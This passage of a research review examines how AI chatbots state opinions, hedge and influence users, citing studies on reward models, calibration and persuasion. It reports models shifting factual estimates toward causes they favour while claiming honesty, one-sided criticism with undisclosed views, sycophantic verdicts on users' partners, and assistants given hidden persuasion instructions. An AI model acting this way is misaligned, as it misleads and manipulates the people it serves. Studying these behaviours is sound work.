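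A safer method would discard inaccurate answers first and then apply the rule to the rest. Here, it would select the second answer. Somebody would still have to decide what is accurate, and people who reject the evidence would probably reject that decision too. Hall acknowledges a similar limit on his own measure, saying that some matters of fact or principle may need to matter more than how slanted an answer seems.

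Many political questions need both steps. Whether schools should require vaccination depends partly on how safe and effective vaccines are, which evidence can settle. It also depends on how much weight to give to parents' freedom and to other children's safety. For that part of the question, equal approval is a reasonable test of whether a chatbot has treated both sides fairly.

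## Whether answers present opinion as fact

A chatbot that supports a car ban can present its support as a judgement or state it as if it were a fact. Readers who take the judgement for a fact have less reason to compare it with their own, so the wording of an opinion matters as well as the side it takes.

An answer presents opinion as fact if it states a contested evaluation without attributing it to anyone, giving reasons that mark it as a judgement, or acknowledging that people disagree. The test is limited to contested evaluations because a chatbot misleads nobody by flatly stating a value judgement such as "Slavery was wrong".

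### One opinion in four versions

All four of these answers to "Should my city ban cars from the centre?" favour the ban:

| Version | Answer | Opinion as fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "Yes. A ban is the right policy for any modern city." | Yes |
| Attributed view | "The city's doctors' association supports a ban because of the effect of exhaust fumes on children." | No |
| First-person view | "I think it should, because I'd put quiet streets ahead of drivers' convenience. Someone who drives to work may see it differently." | No |
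| Selected facts | "Streets without cars are quieter and have fewer crashes. Several cities have closed their centres to traffic, and visitor numbers rose." | No, but it still steers the reader |

An answer can give a reason or an attribution that adds no useful information. "A ban is right because cars ruin cities" supports one bare assertion with another. A reason that puts quiet streets ahead of drivers' convenience would show the reader the trade-off behind the opinion. "Experts agree that a ban is right" doesn't identify any experts whose views the reader could check.

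The fourth version passes because every sentence in it is a factual claim. The judgement lies in what it leaves out, such as the effect on people who have to drive. Researchers who sort text sentence by sentence would miss this. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) has a model label a statement "objective" if evidence could prove it true or false, and "subjective" if it expresses a value judgement or uses evaluative language. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) uses similar labels but counts all reported speech as objective, because its aim is to identify only the writer's own opinions. Under that rule, an answer could quote five supporters of the ban and no opponents and still contain no subjective sentences.

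### News answers

Journalists applied a similar test to answers about the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. They rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, partly on whether the answers separated opinion from fact. They found significant problems with this in 6% of the 2,709 answers to a shared set of questions.

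When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". This was a politician's opinion, which Copilot took from an interview without attributing it. In other cases, the assistant added the opinion itself. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Donald Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs and cited a Belgian broadcaster that had used neither word. Journalists found significant problems with added opinions in 141 of the 2,221 answers that used the broadcasters' content or claimed to.

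Some of the journalists' standards were strict. Dutch evaluators objected when ChatGPT described climate measures as "positive steps", because some people consider them inadequate or harmful. One reason to object to "positive" is that many readers would not notice it, but a writer who avoided every such word would find it hard to write about climate policy. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 1% to 17% across the participating organisations, and differences in strictness may explain part of that range.

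The 6% figure also can't be used as an estimate for contested questions, because most of the questions were about events, such as how long Putin has been president, and gave an assistant little reason to express an opinion.

### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

People also ask chatbots for judgements, for example about who was in the wrong in a family quarrel. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, tested how four models respond. They chose 23 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who behaved badly, using only posts where no verdict got more than 60% of the votes. They then had GPT-4.1 Mini write 690 similar requests, covering 23 kinds of dilemma and ten kinds of relationship.

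None of the models refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its answers. GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models did so in fewer than half of theirs, and otherwise offered thoughts on the situation without saying who was wrong. Another model labelled the answers, and its labels matched human labels 87% of the time. The two people who supplied the human labels agreed only moderately, so whether an answer contains a verdict can itself be a matter of judgement.

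More than half of each model's answers contained over five tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and many of the answers gave no verdict. This makes it hard to say simply that chatbots present moral opinions as facts.

But a count of tentative words does not show which claims are hedged. "Perhaps a direct conversation would help" hedges the advice. An answer can contain several sentences like that and still begin, as one of Gemini's did, with "Here's why your dad's response is problematic". That wording presents the verdict as settled and the reasons that follow as an explanation of it. The answer would do better on the test if it stated the priorities behind the verdict, such as putting the user's independence ahead of the father's feelings.

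### Advice that leans without saying so

In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of questions. They put 220 contested questions to six models, on subjects from student debt to whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands. They first made each model choose a side several times on each question, and treated its usual choice as its position. In new conversations, a user who leaned towards one side then asked for help thinking the question through.

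If the user leaned against the model's own choice, the model criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of its replies. If the user leaned the same way as the model, it did so in only 16%. The models seldom presented the criticism as coming from a view of their own:

| Model | Replies that criticised the user's position one-sidedly | Share of those replies that stated a view as the model's own |
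|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

Across all six models, 85% of the critical replies did not state a view as the model's own. The models stated a view as their own more often when the user asked for advice about their own decision, but still in only 15% of all replies.

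Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply and almost never called it an opinion, which is close to the bare assertion about the car ban. On public policy, Meta's Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the questions when forced to choose, but it reached no verdict in about 88% of its replies to users and never stated a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 withheld a verdict on policy just as often, but it took a strong position on only 4% of those questions, so it had few strong positions to withhold. Pradhan and colleagues say that Muse "conceals" its position, but if Muse also presents both sides fairly, it is only showing the professional reticence that Anthropic asks of Claude.

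The 85% figure probably overstates how often models present opinion as fact, because it counts a view as disclosed opinion only if the model states it as its own. Suppose a user leans towards keeping quiet about a colleague's mistake, and the model replies, "Reporting it protects the next customer but will cost you your colleague's trust, and the customer's safety matters more." The reply is one-sided and never uses the word "I", but the reader can see what the model is weighing. Language models also did all the scoring, and nobody has yet compared their disclosure labels with human ones.

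### When the facts depend on the values

Researchers can catch some cases like the fourth answer about the car ban by changing a detail that should make no difference and checking whether the model's factual claims change. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots all the giraffes in the world have in total. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate above a certain number would send money to a good cause and a lower one would send it to a bad cause. In other prompts, the causes were swapped.

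Most models' estimates shifted somewhat towards the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an estimate below 40 million to help it. A summary of the model's reasoning shows the estimate falling from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances that it was honest. The user would have received 36 million as a plain answer to a factual question.

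In a task closer to ordinary use, a user considering a less interesting job at another company asked for research papers on how much it matters that a job is interesting. Claude models' answers endorsed the importance of interesting work more or less strongly depending on which companies the user had named, and most of the tested models never mentioned a possible bias. The user would see a list of studies and a summary, with no stated opinion to disagree with.

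Betley and colleagues caution that the effects are often small and that some of the tasks are artificial. They also developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude first, so the results can't be used to rank companies' models. The method works only when there is a detail to vary, such as the name of a company, so it can't be applied when a user simply asks about the car ban.

### How training discourages uncertain wording

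An assistant that never says "I'm not sure" will also sound certain about matters of opinion. Research on this began with factual questions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. When given only the question, the models expressed certainty or doubt in just 5% of answers. When told to show how confident they were, they expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

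This error rate applies only to answers written in response to special prompts. The expressions of confidence and doubt were somewhat informative, because 53% of the confident answers were right, compared with 32% of the doubtful ones. But most answers expressed neither, and people take plain statements as confident. In a trivia game with 25 participants, people relied on an answer about 90% of the time whether it began "I'm certain it's" or just "It's". When the answer expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

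Zhou and colleagues traced the habit of sounding certain to training on human feedback. OpenAI's base model and its supervised version expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often than doubt. A public reward model gave plain answers to questions about capital cities an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for answers that expressed certainty and −1.86 for answers that expressed doubt. In the four datasets behind this reward model, texts that expressed doubt won 9% less often than plain texts when the two were compared. Expressing certainty gave no advantage, so raters apparently disliked doubt more than they liked confidence.

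The raters' bias was much milder than the reward model's. Doubtful texts won 9% less often, so the plain text won at most about 55% of the time. The reward model scored plain answers 5.89 higher than doubtful ones, which under the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the plain answer would win more than 99% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the test, since a short answer about a capital city offers little else to judge. The raters may also have had good reason to prefer plain texts, because doubtful ones may have been wrong more often.

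Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed that last possibility by holding the answer constant. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to the end of each, and checked which version a reward model scored higher. They tested ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, which can serve as one:

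| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same good answer: chose the high-confidence version | 97% | 60% |
| Same bad answer: chose the high-confidence version | 87% | 59% |
| Good answer with low confidence against bad answer with high confidence: chose the bad one | 59% | 36% |
| Good answer against bad answer, no confidence stated: chose the bad one | 8% | 25% |

A single line therefore made ArmoRM choose the worse answer most of the time. Leng and colleagues also found that models reported higher confidence in their answers after preference training with PPO or DPO than after supervised training alone.

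Neither study tested opinions, but it is reasonable to infer that the findings extend to them, because "it may depend on what you value" closely resembles the wording these reward models score lower. PRISM's participants also gave lower scores to answers that disclaimed personal opinions. The inference has limits, since models in Ayad and Mitra's study that had been through later training used tentative words freely when discussing family quarrels, and developers that want neutral answers can reward them directly.

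### Why calibration training does not settle questions of value

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes a way to train for this, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

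reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions. Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.40 (0.7 − 0.3) if it reports 100% confidence, 0.45 if it reports 50%, and 0.49, the maximum, if it reports 70%. In general, when an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximises its average reward by reporting q = p, which gives p². Since p² rises with p, the reward also favours choosing the answer most likely to be right. Ordinary training that rewards only correctness made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of question outside its training.

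Someone has to supply c. They can get it from a sound meter for "Will the ban make the centre quieter?", but they have no value to enter for "Should the city ban cars?" A developer could use the share of people who support the ban, but the model would then learn to forecast opinion. Its statement "I'm 60% sure the city should ban cars" would be misleading, because it would mean that 60% of people want a ban.

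Leng and colleagues' own remedies illustrate the risk, because they rely on a reward model instead of a check on correctness. One of them adjusts the reward for an answer by

2 × (reward − recent average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose an answer in favour of the car ban earns a reward of 1.0 when the recent average is 0.5. The adjustment raises the reward to 1.4 if the stated confidence is 0.9 and lowers it to 0.7 if the stated confidence is 0.2. On factual questions, a high reward is a rough sign that the answer is correct, and the method did improve calibration there. On the car ban, the method would teach the model to express confidence in whichever opinion the reward model scores highly.

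Calibration can help with the factual parts of an answer about values. Asked about a proposed ban, for example, a model could say how confident it is that the ban will reduce noise or that shops will lose customers, and let the user weigh the two. Scoring answers for correctness cannot teach the model to tell factual claims from value judgements, so that requires separate training.

### When hedging is the mistake

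A model that marked every evaluation as disputed would pass the test but sometimes give a worse answer. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, asked seven models 23 questions about basic rights, such as "Should Kurds have the right to own property?", for 205 national and ethnic groups. They took the rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which applies to everyone, so they expected a plain yes each time. They counted a response as hedging if it brought in an opposing view without firmly rejecting it.

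No model hedged about slavery or torture. The models hedged most about the right to take part in elections, and affirmed the right to return to one's country least often. One model answered yes when asked about one group's right to return, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but called the matter complex when asked about another group's and included a section of arguments against it, including national security.

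Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups, GPT-4.1 for 10.7%, and the other models for less than 8%. These percentages make hedging sound more common than it was, because each group had 23 questions and Gemini's figure could come from as few as 59 of 4,738 responses. The more serious finding is that four of the seven models hedged significantly more often for some groups than for others. For some groups, a model hedged on as many as six of the 23 questions. Adding "given their history" to the question made every model hedge more.

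Javed and colleagues ask models to state value judgements flatly. Nearly everyone would agree with them on slavery, but the right of return is harder. International law supports it in general, though governments and exiles argue bitterly over who qualifies, and a user may want to know that. A model could affirm the right first and then explain the dispute over how it applies. But it is indefensible for a model to affirm the right for one people and present it as debatable for another when the question is the same.

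Models can also give neutral answers to contested questions but favour one side when they judge arguments about them. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves. When they compared a short case for each side, they picked a winner far more often, even though they could declare a tie. The researchers conclude that training for balanced answers may create only "a facade of neutrality".

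A judging model may pick a winner because one case is better argued, and the researchers found that the quality of reasoning did affect the models' judgements. The neutral answers also depended partly on the prompt. In an early trial, GPT-4o often chose a side unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral option. But the difference between the two roles still matters for AI feedback, because a developer could start with a model that sounds balanced about the car ban, use it as the judge, and end up with comparisons that consistently favour one side.

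### Does "I think" help?

The effect of careful wording depends on how people read it, and many seem ready to treat a chatbot's opinion as something more objective. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) found that people expect more objective and informative responses from an AI than from another person, even to the same question. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, several participants valued AI as an objective third party in a conflict, though others doubted it could understand the people involved.

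There is less evidence on whether users can tell a model's opinions from its factual claims. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a noticeable gap between the stance an AI took and the stance participants thought it took. People who misread a chatbot's stance will probably also have trouble noticing which of its sentences are opinions. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots said it was easy to tell what was true.

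The simplest remedy is to begin an opinion with "I think", which tells the reader that a judgement follows and whose it is. The phrase can also be accurate, in the limited sense that the model has a leaning that affects its advice. Pradhan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three open models. Even for Ministral, which followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, the classifier predicted which side the model itself would have chosen with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When the researchers pushed the activations the other way, two of the three models reversed their advice.

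However, "I think" may not indicate a lasting position. When Pradhan and colleagues asked the six models to argue for a given side, the models stated that side as their own view in about 99% of responses, whichever side it was. They were following instructions, but a reader who saw only the response could not distinguish it from a settled opinion. Sycophancy can also make the stated view change with the user. A participant in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found a chatbot unreliable because it "changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once".

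The phrase "I think" also suggests a person with convictions. Ayad and Mitra list first-person wording among the cues that make a chatbot seem human, and warn that this impression may lead people to rely on it too much. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the first person in 84% of its answers about everyday conflicts and GPT-4.1 Mini in only 12%, but GPT-4.1 Mini scored higher for warmth and human-like style, so dropping "I" does not by itself make a chatbot seem less human. Unlike a friend who says "I think your father was wrong", a chatbot cannot draw on years of knowing both people and will not have to face them afterwards. Its opinion may come more from a rater's taste or a written rule than from anything about the father. OpenAI's alternative, letting a model say that it has no opinions, avoids suggesting a person but misleads the user if the model's answers still favour one side.

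A chatbot can mark a judgement without using "I": "The case for a ban rests on putting quiet streets ahead of drivers' convenience, and people who rank them the other way tend to oppose it." This passes the test and shows the user which judgement they might disagree with. It works for advice too, if the chatbot also says which ranking its recommendation depends on. Rewording would not fix the fourth answer about the car ban, because every sentence in it is a factual claim and the missing piece is information about the drivers.

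## How people use and are influenced by models' value judgements

Studies of real conversations show which judgements people ask a chatbot for and how it replies, but they rarely show whether those people's views change afterwards. Experiments can measure such changes, but the researchers usually instruct the model to argue for a particular position.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe falsehoods, act against their own values, or make value judgements that are not really theirs. They call the last of these value judgement distortion. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, they mainly measured the potential for distortion, judged by how far the user handed moral judgement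 over to Claude.

One Claude model screened out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as coding help, and another rated the rest. Anthropic gives these approximate frequencies in its summary of the study:

| Level | What the user does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong, for example whether the user is a good person | 1 in 210 |
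| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude, for example by trusting only its ethical guidance | 1 in 2,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 50,000 of them daily. The figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of cases, but the estimated rate is 1 in 70 at one level and 1 in 210 at the next.

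Counting all three kinds of potential together, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle reached the moderate or severe level, compared with about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and under 1% for software.

To protect privacy, a model grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. In one group of severe cases, Claude repeatedly judged users' romantic partners, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave. In another, it judged neighbours, relatives, business opponents and public figures, sometimes dividing the blame by percentage. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed them. Claude usually had only the user's account of the person it was judging.

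The models Ayad and Mitra tested often hedged or gave no verdict on simulated family quarrels, but each test was a single request. The severe conversations in Sharma's study lasted dozens or even hundreds of exchanges, so short tests may miss much of this behaviour.

A moral verdict from Claude need not distort a person's values. Someone whose partner hits them, for example, may need to hear that this is abuse. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser can be harmless, but their definition of distortion assumes that each person must discover their own values. They did not measure how often Claude's verdicts were right, which would matter to a reader who thinks moral advice can be right or wrong.

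They found signs that some users had acted on false beliefs and that others regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. In the December sample, they found no case of a user adopting a value judgement that was not their own. However, their method could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, and someone who has come to see their partner as Claude described them may never notice that their view has changed.

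### What users approve of

Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, especially from about June 2025.

The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, so the new models alone can't explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't explain it alone either, because the rate also rose within those topics. The people leaving ratings may have changed too. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users leave ratings to complain about mistakes, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations. The trend therefore does not establish that Claude became more likely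 to give verdicts.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgement distortion. Approval was below average when users seemed to have adopted a judgement that was not their own, but this is partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify those conversations. The higher approval also doesn't prove that people like being given verdicts, since nobody rated the same conversation without one.

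If users do prefer verdicts, training on their ratings would make models give verdicts more often, and strong optimisation could make this a habit even if the preference is modest. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy included an added reward based on user ratings.

Developers can also train on a reward model built for broader aims. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used a model to help write 360 artificial conversations in which the next reply could take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each conversation, and another model labelled the replies that took over the user's judgement. The researchers then drew sets of replies and kept the highest-scoring reply from each set. If the reward model penalised taking over the user's judgement, such replies would be kept less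 often as the sets grew larger.

Their share barely changed. The reward model sometimes scored a reply that took over the user's judgement above one that did not, but it did not strongly favour either kind overall. The labels were noisy, and two replies with the same advice could receive different labels because one added "but you know best". Still, the result suggests that training with this reward model would do little to stop a language model from giving verdicts if it had learned to do so elsewhere.

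### The values Claude expresses

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a wider range of conversations. They started with 700,000 from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a model to select the 308,210 in which Claude's answers relied more on interpretation than on facts, and then to list the values that each answer stated or implied. For example, if a user complains that a job does not suit them, advice to reshape the role implies that personal agency matters, while advice to use the job to learn new skills implies that professional growth matters.

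The most common values were helpfulness (in 23% of conversations), professionalism (23%), transparency (17%), clarity (17%) and thoroughness (14%). These are standards for doing a job well, and they reveal little about Claude's position on contested questions. Rarer values are more informative. For example, Claude was unusually likely to express "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice, whereas another adviser might put loyalty or forgiveness first.

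The researchers also classified how Claude responded to the user's values. Their published percentages include conversations in which the model found no values to respond to, about a third of the total. Leaving those out gives a clearer picture:

| Claude's response | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share where Claude had user values to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the user's values | 42.7% | 66% |
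| Acknowledges them neutrally | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframes them | 6.6% | 10% |
| Resists them | 5.4% | 8% |

Claude mostly resisted strongly when users wanted harmful or explicit content. Reframing was most common in conversations about mental health and relationships, where a user might stress self-improvement and Claude would respond with emotional validation. In 20% of supportive responses to users who had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

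Claude stated its values openly more often when it resisted or reframed the user's values. When it agreed with the user, it tended to leave its values implicit, so users had less reason to notice them.

Claude both wrote the answers and identified their values, so it may have found helpfulness too readily. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the values it extracted, but they may have accepted plausible labels where they would have chosen different ones themselves.

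### Experiments with moral dilemmas

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot can change people's moral judgements. They built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

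Each dilemma describes a harmful act. In half of them the act brings a large benefit, so the two theories conflict. In the other half the benefit is too small, and both theories reject the act. The standard scoring method uses the difference between the two halves:

U = share of acts rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

D = share of acts rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − U)

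U measures utilitarian inclination and D measures deontological inclination. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with a small benefit and four of the ten with a large benefit has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73.

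Lyu and colleagues interpret this persistence as a sign that people had absorbed the principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so they may have remembered the conclusions they reached with the chatbot. Testing them on new dilemmas would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that had no chatbot. Afterwards, all participants rated 11 hypothetical local government proposals, on issues such as abortion rights, the death penalty and compulsory organ donation. The deontological chatbot strengthened participants' deontological inclination, and people with a stronger inclination were less willing to vote for each policy. The researchers estimate that, by strengthening this inclination, the chatbot lowered willingness to vote for a policy by 0.22 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. They found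 no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot. Because the affected policies appeal to different political sides, the shift looks more like reluctance to change the law than a move to the left or right.

However, nobody cast a real vote. The estimate also assumes that moral inclination causes people's views on policy, but the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbots.

Other studies disagree about whether a chatbot has to give reasons to influence people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on a dilemma influenced people even when it came without an argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that unexplained recommendations had less effect, while recommendations with reasons influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans. Either way, an answer that gives reasons can strongly influence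 people, even if it makes the values behind it clearer than a bare assertion would.

### Experiments with political arguments

In two experiments with 19,145 people in total, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had seven models argue with participants about a $15 minimum wage or lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. The models were more persuasive than campaign adverts. On immigration, a conversation raised support by about 20 percentage points and an advert by about 14. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for an advert in an earlier experiment.

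In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 19 points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. All four were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal position. Claude, for example, moved opponents of the policies 26 points towards them, but moved supporters only 12 points away. Each model argued against the participant's existing view, so only participants who started out conservative on these issues heard the liberal case. They may have been easier to persuade, so the result doesn't show that the models argue better for the side they lean towards.

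Chen and colleagues measured opinions straight after the conversation and did not test whether people acted on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured real behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 people, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were not correlated, so the size of a change in opinion is a poor guide to what people will do.

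### Persuasion in ordinary use

In these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and told the model to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice. After a month of getting used to it, 3,160 registered voters from three US states took part.

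For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation naturally allowed it. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

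One reason is that openings were rare. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers chose a topic with many openings and added features during the experiment to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity is not the full explanation, because even among people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention probably has much less effect than a conversation devoted to the subject.

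Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is convincing for a secret campaign on one policy, but a chatbot's default lean affects the answer whenever a user asks about the subject. In a smaller test closer to that situation, the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that either presented it favourably or weighed its pros and cons. Those who used the favourable version were 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media afterwards, and 0.10 more positive three weeks later. A chatbot that leans towards the car ban may therefore have little effect on people who never ask about it and a modest effect on those who do.

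Users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. The rarity of political requests is little reassurance about personal advice, because users who want a verdict on a partner or relative raise the subject themselves and may return to it many times. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that talking to a sycophantic model about a real personal conflict made people less willing to repair the relationship.

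### Whether disclosure reduces the influence

Warnings can make people harder for AI to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers or users can prompt models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this brief warning cut the change in participants' beliefs by about 48%. It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

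DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a more partisan message. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. People who got this message wrote more and argued back. The message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party, but a milder version without the picture had nearly the same effect.

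In this experiment ChatGPT defended the consensus among economists. Without the message, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw it. Disclosing a model's lean can therefore make people resist sound arguments as well as slanted ones.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an assistant that suggested biased ways to continue their sentences. The attitudes of those who used the assistant moved towards the position it favoured, and most of them did not notice the bias. Warning them before or after the task made no difference. The suggestions also influenced people more than reading the same text did. One explanation is that people can argue with a chatbot that makes a case to them, but when they accept its suggestion, the opinion becomes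 part of their own writing.

Noticing a model's bias may not protect people from it either. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan models shifted people's policy opinions and how they divided a budget. Recognising the bias gave people little protection. Similarly, in the study of ChatGPT's moral advice, people followed the advice whether or not they knew it came from ChatGPT.

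These experiments tested warnings about the model, not labels on its opinions. The closest evidence on labels comes from Chen and colleagues, who had a model rate how much each persuasive conversation acknowledged uncertainty and trade-offs. Conversations with more hedging changed people's minds less, but this is a correlation, and the models may have hedged more with people who were already resisting. A direct test would give people the same advice on the car ban as a bare assertion, with "I think" in front of it, or with the priorities behind it stated. It should measure both whether people agree and whether they can tell which parts are opinion, because a good label might help them judge the advice without making them less likely to follow it.

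## Who is answerable for a model's values, and what should be disclosed

Someone who objects to a chatbot's opinion on the car ban could blame the rater who preferred a similar answer, the contractor that trained the rater, the developer, the business that put the chatbot on its website, or the user who asked a loaded question. How to divide the blame depends partly on what the developer asked its raters to do, which developers rarely make clear.

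### Three roles for raters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn a fact or the views of a community. In the authority role, they act as representatives of the public and decide how the model should behave, and the designers have reason to comply even if they disagree.

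Suppose a model writes, "Drivers who oppose the ban are just too lazy to walk", and the developer wants to know whether this is offensive. The developer asks 100 raters, 40 of whom drive to work. The sentence offends 34 of the drivers and 21 of the others, or 55 in all. The developer's staff think it is rude but acceptable. In the city where people will use the chatbot, 70% of residents drive to work.

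| | Extension | Evidence about the community | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should rate | People who tend to agree with the designers | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
| What to ask | Does this break company policy? | Would most people here find this offensive? | Should the chatbot be able to write this? |
| How to treat disagreement | As error, checked against the designers' labels | As information about the community | As a normal part of voting |
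| What to record | One verdict | The share of people who are offended | The result of a fair vote |

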